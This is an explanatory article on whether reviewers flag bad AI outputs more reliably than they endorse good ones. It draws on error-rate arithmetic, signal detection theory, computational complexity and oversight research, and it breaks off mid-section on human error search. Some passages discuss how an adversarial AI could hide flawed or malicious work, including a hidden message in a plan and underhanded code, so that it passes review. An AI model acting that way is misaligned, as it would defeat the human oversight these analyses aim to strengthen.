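# Is flagging bad AI outputs easier and more reliable than endorsing good ones?

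## What flagging and endorsing mean, and how their reliability is measured

A person or AI model checking an AI system's work can flag it as bad or endorse it as good enough to rely on. Flagging is commonly thought to be easier and safer, because a critic needs to find only one mistake, while an endorser has to vouch for the whole work. If that is right, people could keep AI systems in check by rejecting bad work even where they cannot certify good work. Whether it is right depends a good deal on what "easier" and "more reliable" mean.

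Mathematical proofs are a convenient first case. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems from First Proof, a test that a group of mathematicians had set for AI systems. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* reports that the company initially believed the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further community analysis. The company gave at least five other attempts a high chance of being correct, and several more remained under review.

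A reviewer can flag an output, endorse it, or leave it undecided by doing neither. A flag is a verdict that the output is bad, with or without a stated flaw. An endorsement is a verdict that the output is good enough to rely on. A flag that blocks the output from use is a veto. If a reviewer reads some code and makes no comment, that silence is an endorsement only if the system around the reviewer treats it as one, for example by shipping the code. Reviewers can disagree about what counts as "good enough", even in mathematics. Scientific American reports that, for a second batch of AI proofs in 2026, the organisers counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, and that some answers were borderline.

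Some automated checkers have explicit rules for staying undecided, and the two described here require more for an endorsement than for a flag. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents turn a task into a list of required conditions and test each one. A single conclusive failure makes the verdict "refuted", while "verified" requires every condition to hold. A crash or an unfinished check counts as no evidence, so uncertainty "never becomes a pass." In the fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the judge model must point to at least one contradicting passage to call a claim refuted. To call a claim supported, it must point to a supporting passage and also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.

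Reviewers who are offered a way to stay undecided may still pick a side. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four language models claims that a fact-checking dataset marks as having conflicting evidence. The models answered "supports" or "refutes" on 21.3% to 48.0% of them, even though the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it.

Flagging and endorsing are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for unaided people to judge. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus on systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. An older definition, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), focuses on making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient for training. Bodkin, Sokhansanj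 and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The main proposals are debate, recursive reward modelling and process reward models. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of the task. In recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators do part of the judging, under supervision that ultimately rests on people. Process reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank the three for real-world agents. Much of the hope for these methods rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it, as CeSIA's textbook chapter *Oversight*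 explains. Whether flagging is easier than endorsing is a narrower question about two outcomes of the same check.

### Five meanings of "easier and more reliable"

Suppose that a reviewer must either flag an output or pass it, and that the system treats a pass as an endorsement. The reviewer can then make only two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that the reviewer flags. Each error counts against both verdicts. For example, passing a bad proof is both a missed flag and a mistaken endorsement. The reliability of flagging and of endorsing therefore depends on the same two rates, and a reviewer can't be good at one but poor at the other. The claim that flagging is easier must mean something more specific, and it has at least five possible meanings.

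"Easier" could mean that flagging takes less effort. Huyen gives the example of a book summary in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. Anyone can reject gibberish at a glance, but a reviewer may have to read the book to vouch for a coherent summary. Flagging takes less effort here because the summary is obviously bad. Flagging a fluent summary that gets one chapter wrong takes as much reading as endorsing a correct one.

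It could also mean that reviewers make fewer errors on bad outputs than on good ones, so the false acceptance rate is lower than the false rejection rate. These error rates are easy to confuse with the share of verdicts that are correct. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that reviewers endorse, and the false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that they flag. Somebody who has to act on a flag needs to know how often flags are correct.

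Agreement between reviewers is another measure of reliability. A second reviewer may be more likely to repeat the first reviewer's flag than the first reviewer's pass. Agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy because nobody needs to know the right answer, but two reviewers can make the same mistake.

Lastly, flags might be more useful for training. An endorsement gives a model an example to imitate, while a bare flag only rules something out, but flags can be easier to obtain. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which state only that a particular answer is wrong. Experts with narrow knowledge can supply these labels on tasks that none of them could fully judge. The method combines plentiful complementary labels with scarce ordinary ones, though complementary labels alone are enough for an unbiased estimate of how well an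 AI system performs.

### The same reviewer with different base rates

The share of verdicts that are right depends on something outside the reviewer: the base rate, meaning the share of all outputs that are bad before review. Write B for the base rate, A for the false acceptance rate and R for the false rejection rate. Then

Share of flags that are right = B(1 − A) / [B(1 − A) + (1 − B)R]

Share of endorsements that are right = (1 − B)(1 − R) / [(1 − B)(1 − R) + BA]

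In each formula, the numerator counts the correct verdicts of that kind and the denominator counts all verdicts of that kind. Suppose a reviewer with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10% checks 1,000 outputs. If 100 are bad, the reviewer flags 80 of them and also flags 90 of the 900 good ones, so 90 of the 170 flags are wrong. If 600 are bad, the reviewer flags 480 of them and 40 of the 400 good ones, so only 40 of the 520 flags are wrong.

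| Bad outputs in 1,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Right endorsements | Wrong endorsements | Share of flags right | Share of endorsements right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 810 | 20 | 47% | 98% |
| 600 | 480 | 40 | 360 | 120 | 92% | 75% |

The reviewer has the same two error rates in both rows, but endorsements are far more trustworthy than flags in the top row and far less trustworthy in the bottom row. For this reviewer, the two are equally reliable at a base rate of about 43%, where each is right 86% of the time.

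In some settings, most AI outputs are bad. Scientific American reported that when the First Proof team ran its own tests in early 2026, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. If 80% of outputs were bad, the reviewer in the table would be right in 97% of flags and 53% of endorsements.

Medical statisticians have long used the same arithmetic for diagnostic tests, calling the results positive and negative predictive value. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* works through a test that detects 90% of sick patients and clears 80% of healthy ones. Where half the patients are sick, 82% of positive results and 89% of negative results are right. Where 5% are sick, the figures are 19% and 99%. For this reason, *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against calculating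 predictive values directly from a study that deliberately includes as many sick people as healthy ones. The warning also applies to AI reviewers. On a test set in which half the outputs are bad, the reviewer from the table is right in 89% of flags and 82% of endorsements, so its flags look more reliable than its endorsements. Where only 10% of outputs are bad, more than half of the same reviewer's flags are false alarms.

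A high share of correct endorsements can also largely reflect how many outputs were good to begin with. If 10% of outputs are bad, an endorsement from this reviewer raises the chance that an output is good from 90% to 98%, while a flag raises the chance that it is bad from 10% to 47%. Comparing changes in odds removes the effect of the base rate. A flag multiplies the odds that an output is bad by (1 − A)/R, which is 8, and an endorsement multiplies the odds that it is good by (1 − R)/A, which is 4.5. Two of the five meanings therefore give opposite answers about this reviewer, whose flags are stronger evidence than endorsements but whose error rate is twice as high on bad outputs as on good ones.

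The base rate also distorts any attempt to judge an AI system by the share of its outputs that pass review. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a model judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The share it passes is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, and too low when more are. If both error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true share:

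True share good = (share passed − A) / (1 − A − R)

The correction fails when the judge hardly ever flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge that misses most defects reports none, its user cannot bound the true number without independent human data.

These calculations all assume that the two error rates stay constant as the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can vary with how common a disease is. Human reviewers who rarely see bad outputs may well change how they look for them.

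### Discriminability and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two causes that can explain why a reviewer has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%, rather than the reverse. Outputs can be placed on a line, further to the right the more signs of trouble the reviewer sees in them. Good outputs cluster towards the left and bad outputs towards the right, but the two groups overlap in the middle. The reviewer flags everything to the right of some threshold and passes everything to the left. The error rates depend on how much the groups overlap and where the threshold is.

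Discriminability is how well a reviewer can tell bad outputs from good ones. The threshold is how much sign of trouble the reviewer needs before flagging an output, and changing it does not change discriminability. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but also flags more good ones by mistake. Only better discriminability reduces both missed bad outputs and wrongly flagged good ones at the same time.

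*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formulas, which assume two bell curves of equal width. H is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer flags, R is the share of good outputs that the reviewer flags, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Discriminability, or d-prime, is z(H) − z(R), and the threshold, or criterion, is −½[z(H) + z(R)]. The reviewer in the worked example has a d-prime of about 2.1 and a criterion of about +0.2, which indicates a slight reluctance to flag. If 10% of outputs are bad and only the threshold changes while d-prime stays fixed, the results are as follows.

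| Signs of trouble needed for a flag | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Share of flags right | Share of endorsements right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 58% | 1% | 82% | 94% |
| Moderate (the worked example) | 20% | 10% | 47% | 98% |
| Slight | 5% | 32% | 25% | 99% |

A reviewer can therefore make their flags more trustworthy by flagging less, without getting any better at judging outputs. In the top row, more than half of the bad outputs get through, and an output that passes is only slightly more likely to be good than outputs overall, 90% of which are good. Highly reliable flags are weak evidence of skill unless we also know how many bad outputs the reviewer missed.

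Two models can have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues tested two language models on a benchmark of whether an AI agent knows when to call an external tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on cases that call for the tool and on cases that do not) were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models could tell the two kinds of case apart about equally well, but they had different thresholds for calling the tool.

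Some failures cannot be explained by where a judge sets its threshold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The models' answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, making human texts appear more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. A bias towards answering "human" would shift the threshold but leave the ranking unchanged. Laubrock also told the models how common AI texts were. An ideal judge would adjust its threshold by a specific amount in response, since weaker evidence justifies a flag when bad cases are common. The models before post-training (the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant) adjusted too little, and most of the post-trained ones adjusted too much.

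A reviewer who may stay undecided uses two thresholds instead of one, flagging outputs that seem bad enough, endorsing those that seem good enough, and leaving the rest undecided. Only with two thresholds can the reviewer set separate, equally demanding standards for flags and endorsements, because with one threshold, a stricter standard for either verdict means a looser standard for the other. Demanding standards for both leave some outputs without a verdict.

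### Agreement between reviewers

Often nobody knows which outputs are really bad, and the only available check is a second reviewer. Let a be the number of outputs that both reviewers flag and d the number that both pass, while b and c count the outputs that only one of them flags. The obvious summary is the share on which they agree, (a + d) divided by the total. It mixes the two verdicts together, however. Specific agreement keeps them apart:

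Agreement on flags = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Agreement on passes = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Agreement on a verdict is roughly the chance that, if one reviewer gives that verdict, the other gives it too. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, illustrate the measure with two rheumatologists who look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. In their first example, both doctors see worsening in 33 cases, neither does in 5, and they disagree on 8. Overall agreement is 83%, but agreement is 89% on "worsening", which corresponds to flagging, and only 56% on "no worsening". In their second example, the doctors again agree on 38 of 46 cases, but worsening is less common, and agreement is 76% on "worsening" and 86% on "no worsening". The rarer verdict looks less reliable in both examples, as it does when reliability is measured by the share of verdicts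 that are right.

Researchers more often report Cohen's kappa, which tries to remove the agreement that two reviewers would reach by luck:

Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often reviewers would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the cases. In the first X-ray example it is 0.685, which makes kappa 0.45. In the second it is 0.533 and kappa is 0.63, although the doctors disagree equally often in both. The more lopsided the verdicts, the more agreement chance alone would produce, and the less room remains for reviewers to agree beyond chance. In extreme cases, kappa can be very low despite high agreement. Two raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gave matching scores to 13 of 14 models on one attribute and to all 14 on another, but kappa was 0.00 both times because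 nearly every model received the same score. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case of high agreement in which kappa is negative.

De Vet and colleagues recommend reporting specific agreement instead of kappa, at least when a clinician wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that kappa rests on the unrealistic assumption that reviewers always guess, and that it tends to understate agreement on rare categories. These criticisms are fair, but specific agreement can also mislead. Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of outputs completely at random would agree on about 95% of their passes and 5% of their flags, so a gap of that size would not show which verdict is easier to give.

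In the first X-ray example, the doctors reached 89% agreement on "worsening" and 56% on "no worsening", but chance alone would produce 80% and 20%. Correcting either figure for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.45. With two reviewers and two verdicts, the chance-corrected figures for flags and endorsements always equal kappa. Kappa alone therefore cannot show that reviewers agree more on flags than on endorsements, and a study that reports specific agreement also needs to report how common each verdict was.

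## Why one flaw can settle a case and a clean search cannot

An endorsement is a universal claim, because it covers every step of a proof, or every input that a program might receive. The logical case for trusting flags more than endorsements has four steps:

1. An output is good enough to rely on only if it has no serious flaw.
2. One serious flaw therefore proves that the output is bad.
3. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the output is good, because there may be a flaw where nobody looked.
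4. So a reviewer can prove that a flag is right, but cannot prove that an endorsement is right.

This asymmetry is only logical. It would hold even if a reviewer needed weeks to find the one flaw, or flagged carelessly and was usually wrong.

The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry in the 1930s. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it, so Popper held that scientists test a theory by trying to refute it. Claims that something exists work the other way round. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a single sighting would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

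Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, applied the same reasoning to computing. One example is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The problem grows with the size of the program. If each of a program's N parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability p<sup>N</sup>. A program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has only a 37% chance of being correct.

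Step 3 has exceptions. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the programmer Hillel Wayne points out that if a function has few possible inputs, a programmer can test all of them. A programmer may also be able to prove that the inputs fall into groups in which a function that works for one input works for all, and then test one input from each group. Dijkstra's own remedy was to reason about the circuit's structure instead of treating it as a black box. A clean search leaves the matter open only if it was incomplete and the reviewer has no argument that covers the unchecked cases.

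### Short certificates

Computer scientists describe this asymmetry more exactly using certificates, which are pieces of evidence that let someone check an answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP is the class for which every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

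Suppose any flaw in an output is short and easy to check once someone has found it. Then "Does this output have a flaw?" is in NP, and "Is this output free of flaws?" is in co-NP. A correct flag always has a short certificate, the flaw itself. A correct endorsement may have none, because NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers, as the programming newsletter Computer Things stresses. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP and co-NP are different. If they are, some true claims of flawlessness have no short certificate.

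### Flaws that never show up

Some failures can't be conclusively observed because they don't happen at any particular moment. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of requirement on a running program. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as two processes entering a critical section at the same time. A violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. However long a request has waited, the answer may still come, so no finite record proves a violation.

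A reviewer who watches a program run can prove that it has broken a safety property, which is a requirement that something bad never happens, but can't prove that it never will. If the requirement is that the program eventually finishes, the reviewer can prove that it has been met by seeing the program finish, but no amount of waiting proves that the program will run forever. Some requirements can't be proved or disproved by watching, such as the requirement that a process make progress infinitely often, because no finite record can show whether it does.

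Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety part and a liveness part. A correct sorting program, for instance, must never finish with the list in the wrong order (safety) and must eventually finish (liveness). Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that acts as a veto, stopping a program when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. It cannot enforce a rule that no user may be denied access forever, because that is not a safety property. Setting a maximum waiting time turns the rule into one, because a missed deadline is a definite event, but stopping the program would still not give the waiting user access. A system that does nothing never does anything bad, as Computer Things notes, so a program's clean record does not show that it is useful.

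### Outputs that are easier to endorse

The argument for flags reverses when a good output only has to give an example of something. If the task is to find the factors of a large number, a reviewer can endorse a correct answer by multiplying the factors. Showing that something doesn't exist can be far harder.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) give an extreme example in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. For n = 7,824 they found a split, which a computer can check in a second. For n = 7,825 no split works, and their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. In a later check, described in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), reconstructing the proof took 508 days of processor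 time, and checking it with a formally verified program took 2,608 days. Even that check establishes the theorem only if the researchers translated the problem correctly into a logical formula.

Programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop, are another example. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) sought the longest that any Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) with five internal states can run before halting. In 1989 two researchers found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and anyone can confirm this by running it. Because nobody had found a better machine in thirty years, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that there was none, but the unsuccessful search could not prove it. The proof had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, and one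 of those enters its endless loop only after more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. Existence claims can also be hard to confirm. The record holder with six states halts after so many steps that no computer could simulate them one by one.

A reviewer can endorse even a universal claim if it has a machine-checked proof, because the reviewer only has to confirm that a valid proof exists. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One zero off the line would refute it, but no list of zeros on the line could prove it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent checking programs accepted the whole proof,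 one in 27 minutes 42 seconds and the other in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误*, 2026).

Endorsement still required judgement, even though those checks were fast. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions behind the Lean community's certification: whether the hypothesis as written in Lean means the same as the ordinary version, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is really the hypothesis, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's core. A computer can do most of this, but people have to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. *Automation and Validation* argues that someone using such tools is far more likely to have proved the wrong thing than to have run into a bug in the prover. It describes formally verified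 collision-avoidance software that was guaranteed to work if two objects flew at precisely constant speed and precisely the same altitude.

Finding a flaw in a proof written in ordinary prose is still easier than confirming that the proof is correct. Torres also reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as the Lean proof, and that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

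### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the gap between checking work and doing it the asymmetry of verification. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, while finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

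An output that is easy to check is not necessarily easier to flag than to endorse. A reviewer can reach either verdict quickly on a sudoku, but would need years to reach either one on the diet. The essay is the example that fits the argument for flags, since one false statement is enough to flag it, while endorsing it requires checking every statement. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. An answer key helps equally with both verdicts, but tests help more with flags, because an output can pass them all and still have a flaw they don't cover.

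John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose answers are by definition easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

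The example does not favour flags over endorsements, though. If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because a reviewer can run the program for that many steps and see it stop. If it never halts, there may be no proof of that. So a correct endorsement always has a certificate here, perhaps a very long one, but a correct flag may not.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a reviewer does not have to judge every possible program. A reviewer who asks for a program that halts and receives one that might not can ask for a clearer one. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It would be hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but the buyer can ask for a taller one. Another commenter suggested that the program's author should also supply a proof that it halts, and that the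 reviewer should send back any proof that is too hard to check. Under both proposals, the reviewer rejects undecided cases. This raises the false rejection rate, but does little harm if an honest author can easily supply something clearer.

Wentworth answered that asking again may not help against an adversary, who will look for flawed work that seems fine to the reviewer. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under such a rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. They disagree about how low the false acceptance rate has to be, which logic alone cannot settle. A chance of being caught may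 deter a fraudster who expects to face many reviews, but it offers little protection if one missed flaw would be catastrophic. A commenter gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden, world-ending message. Even if the plan contains no such message, someone reading it can't easily verify that.

Wentworth also argues that the properties people can easily check may not include the ones that matter. Anyone can tell whether a chair holds their weight, but if their chair, desk and screen are in slightly the wrong positions, they may get a sore neck much later and not work out why. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) has several more examples. Someone choosing a fridge cannot write down a test for which one is best by their own long-term values. If 100 workers each build one part of a product and it fails, a worker may not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether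 their part was to blame. One commenter objected that choosing a fridge is not a formal problem, so the theory of NP does not apply to it. That is correct, but it does not help the reviewer. The difficulty of checking also affects flags, because people cannot point out a flaw if they don't know what to look for.

### A flag can be wrong too

Step 2 of the argument assumes that the reviewer has found a real flaw. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To predict an observation, physicists also have to make assumptions about their instruments and about other parts of physics. If H is the hypothesis, A the other assumptions and O the predicted observation, a failed prediction supports only this inference:

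If H and A are both true, then O is true. O is false. Therefore H is false or A is false.

A failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions used to make the prediction is wrong. Popper accepted that scientists can always save a theory by blaming something else, so he proposed methodological rules against doing this.

A failed check on a piece of code leaves the same uncertainty, because the code, the checker, or the description of what the code should do may be wrong. Wayne came across all three possibilities in one small example, a function that takes a list and an item x and returns the item just before x. The function fails if x comes first, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, correctly reported the error. After Wayne changed the function to return the last item in that case, Dafny reported an error that could occur only if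 the list were empty, even though the list cannot be empty once the function has found x in it.

Wayne later noticed that the formal description of the new function was also wrong. In the list a, r, x, r, the item before x is r, so r is the correct answer. The description rejects that answer because, when r is also the last item in the list, it requires x to be the first. A reviewer who relied on the description could point to a specific input, result and broken rule, and still be wrong to flag the code.

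Wayne concludes that tests can miss bugs but don't raise false alarms, and that the reverse is true of provers. The claim about tests seems too generous, because a test with the wrong expected answer will reject correct code. Flags and endorsements both depend on a standard, so a mistake in the standard can invalidate either. But a flag that names a flaw has the advantage of showing people who disagree about it exactly what to examine.

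### Finding a flaw and confirming one

A short certificate makes a flaw easy to confirm, but somebody has to find the flaw first. The same is true of solutions. A computer can check the split of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, but before Heule and colleagues found that split, the best known one stopped at 7,664. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize this difference between finding and checking for software by comparing programs that discover true statements about code with programs that check statements supplied to them.

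Much of Christiano's optimism in the comment thread rests on this distinction. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, since an attacker can hide one anywhere. But it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, and AI systems could supply the reports. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. Wentworth objected that people who cannot confirm a real flaw will usually not realise they have missed one, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that this is rare. Christiano replied that software allows an independent test, since anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

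However, confirming flaws one at a time does not justify an endorsement. Another commenter described a loop in which an AI system points out a problem, people fix it, and the system looks for the next one. The code may get better each time, but a clean search at the end supports endorsing it only to the extent that the system would probably have found any serious flaw that remained.

### Which verdict has the short certificate?

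An output can make several claims, and some may be easier to flag and others easier to endorse. If a summary contradicts its source, a reviewer can prove it by pointing to one passage. If the summary contains an invented claim, the reviewer has to show that nothing in the source supports it, which may mean reading the whole source. Someone defending the claim would need only one supporting passage. Plans also combine both kinds of claim, because a plan should break no rules and should also reach its goal. The table applies this distinction to common kinds of AI output, assuming that people agree on the standard.

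| Output | What would prove a flag | What would prove an endorsement | Verdict with the short certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in ordinary prose | One step that does not follow, if the gap is serious | Following every step | Flag |
| Proof in Lean | The checker rejects it | The checker accepts it, and the formal statement matches the intended one | Both, though rejecting a proof does not disprove the theorem |
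| Code patch | One input that produces a wrong result | Correct results on every possible input, or a formal proof | Flag |
| Summary | One passage that contradicts it, or an important passage that it leaves out | Comparing it with the whole source | Flag for contradictions and omissions; endorsement for a single claim that the source supports |
| Plan | One step that breaks a rule | Carrying it out and reaching the goal without breaking any rule | Flag for broken rules; neither, in advance, for whether the plan will work |
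| Research proposal | An earlier paper that already answers the question, or a design that could not answer it | Carrying out the research successfully | Flag for specific defects; neither, in advance, for whether the idea is promising |

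## How human reviewers search for errors and decide when to stop

People begin a review with an expectation about the output, search it for errors, stop, and give a verdict. Psychologists have studied each step in the laboratory, mostly with tasks other than checking AI work.

### Expecting the output to be right

A reviewer who knows that a system is usually right has good reason to doubt their own objections. Two biases can add to this doubt. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it more weight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people judged answers from a model they knew was usually, but not always, right.

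In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants made a first guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer with a probability. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

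Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything it said. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but wrong answers still became more convincing. Their final answers divide roughly as follows.

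| | Model right (576 answers) | Model wrong (192 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted the model's answer | 473 | 120 |
| Participant rejected it | 103 | 72 |

Participants accepted 63% of the wrong answers and rejected 18% of the right ones. They were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones (a d-prime of about 0.6) and very reluctant to flag (a criterion of about +0.6). The reluctance was sensible if all errors were equally bad. With a neutral threshold and the same d-prime, they would have caught 62% of the wrong answers instead of 38%, but their overall accuracy would have dropped from 71% to 62%. Only about 41% of their rejections were correct, compared with 80% of their acceptances.

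Even the 72 correct rejections overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of those conversations, the model eventually gave the right answer, and another 12 had explanations such as a mistaken entry or a lucky guess. In the other 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from information it gave. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

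Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general, which suggests that they became more willing to flag. If that were the only change, they should also have become less accurate when the model was right, but the researchers found no matching loss. The arguments may therefore also have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the evidence is weak because the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

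The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 GPT-4 answers, of which 75% were again correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of the freelancers also received research questions suggested by GPT-4. Accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This was still true when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also made them more willing to endorse both.

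Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the model's answer. This mistake is easy to make because a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements. The suggested questions made people move less towards the model's right answers but no less towards its wrong ones, so if anything they made people worse at telling the two apart. Experts had judged only about 40% of those questions likely to be useful.

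Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, though two others did very badly. The group is too small to show that people search better without the model's answer, but there is no sign that seeing it helped.

These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better with a model's help than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the participants' success could have come from answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Reviewers who work this way catch errors only when they know something the model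 doesn't, which happens less often as models improve.

### Searching for rare errors

Expectations also affect what people find when they search. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, "prevalence" being their word for the base rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets. Training does not remove the effect, which also appears in radiologists and airport security officers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America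 have it.

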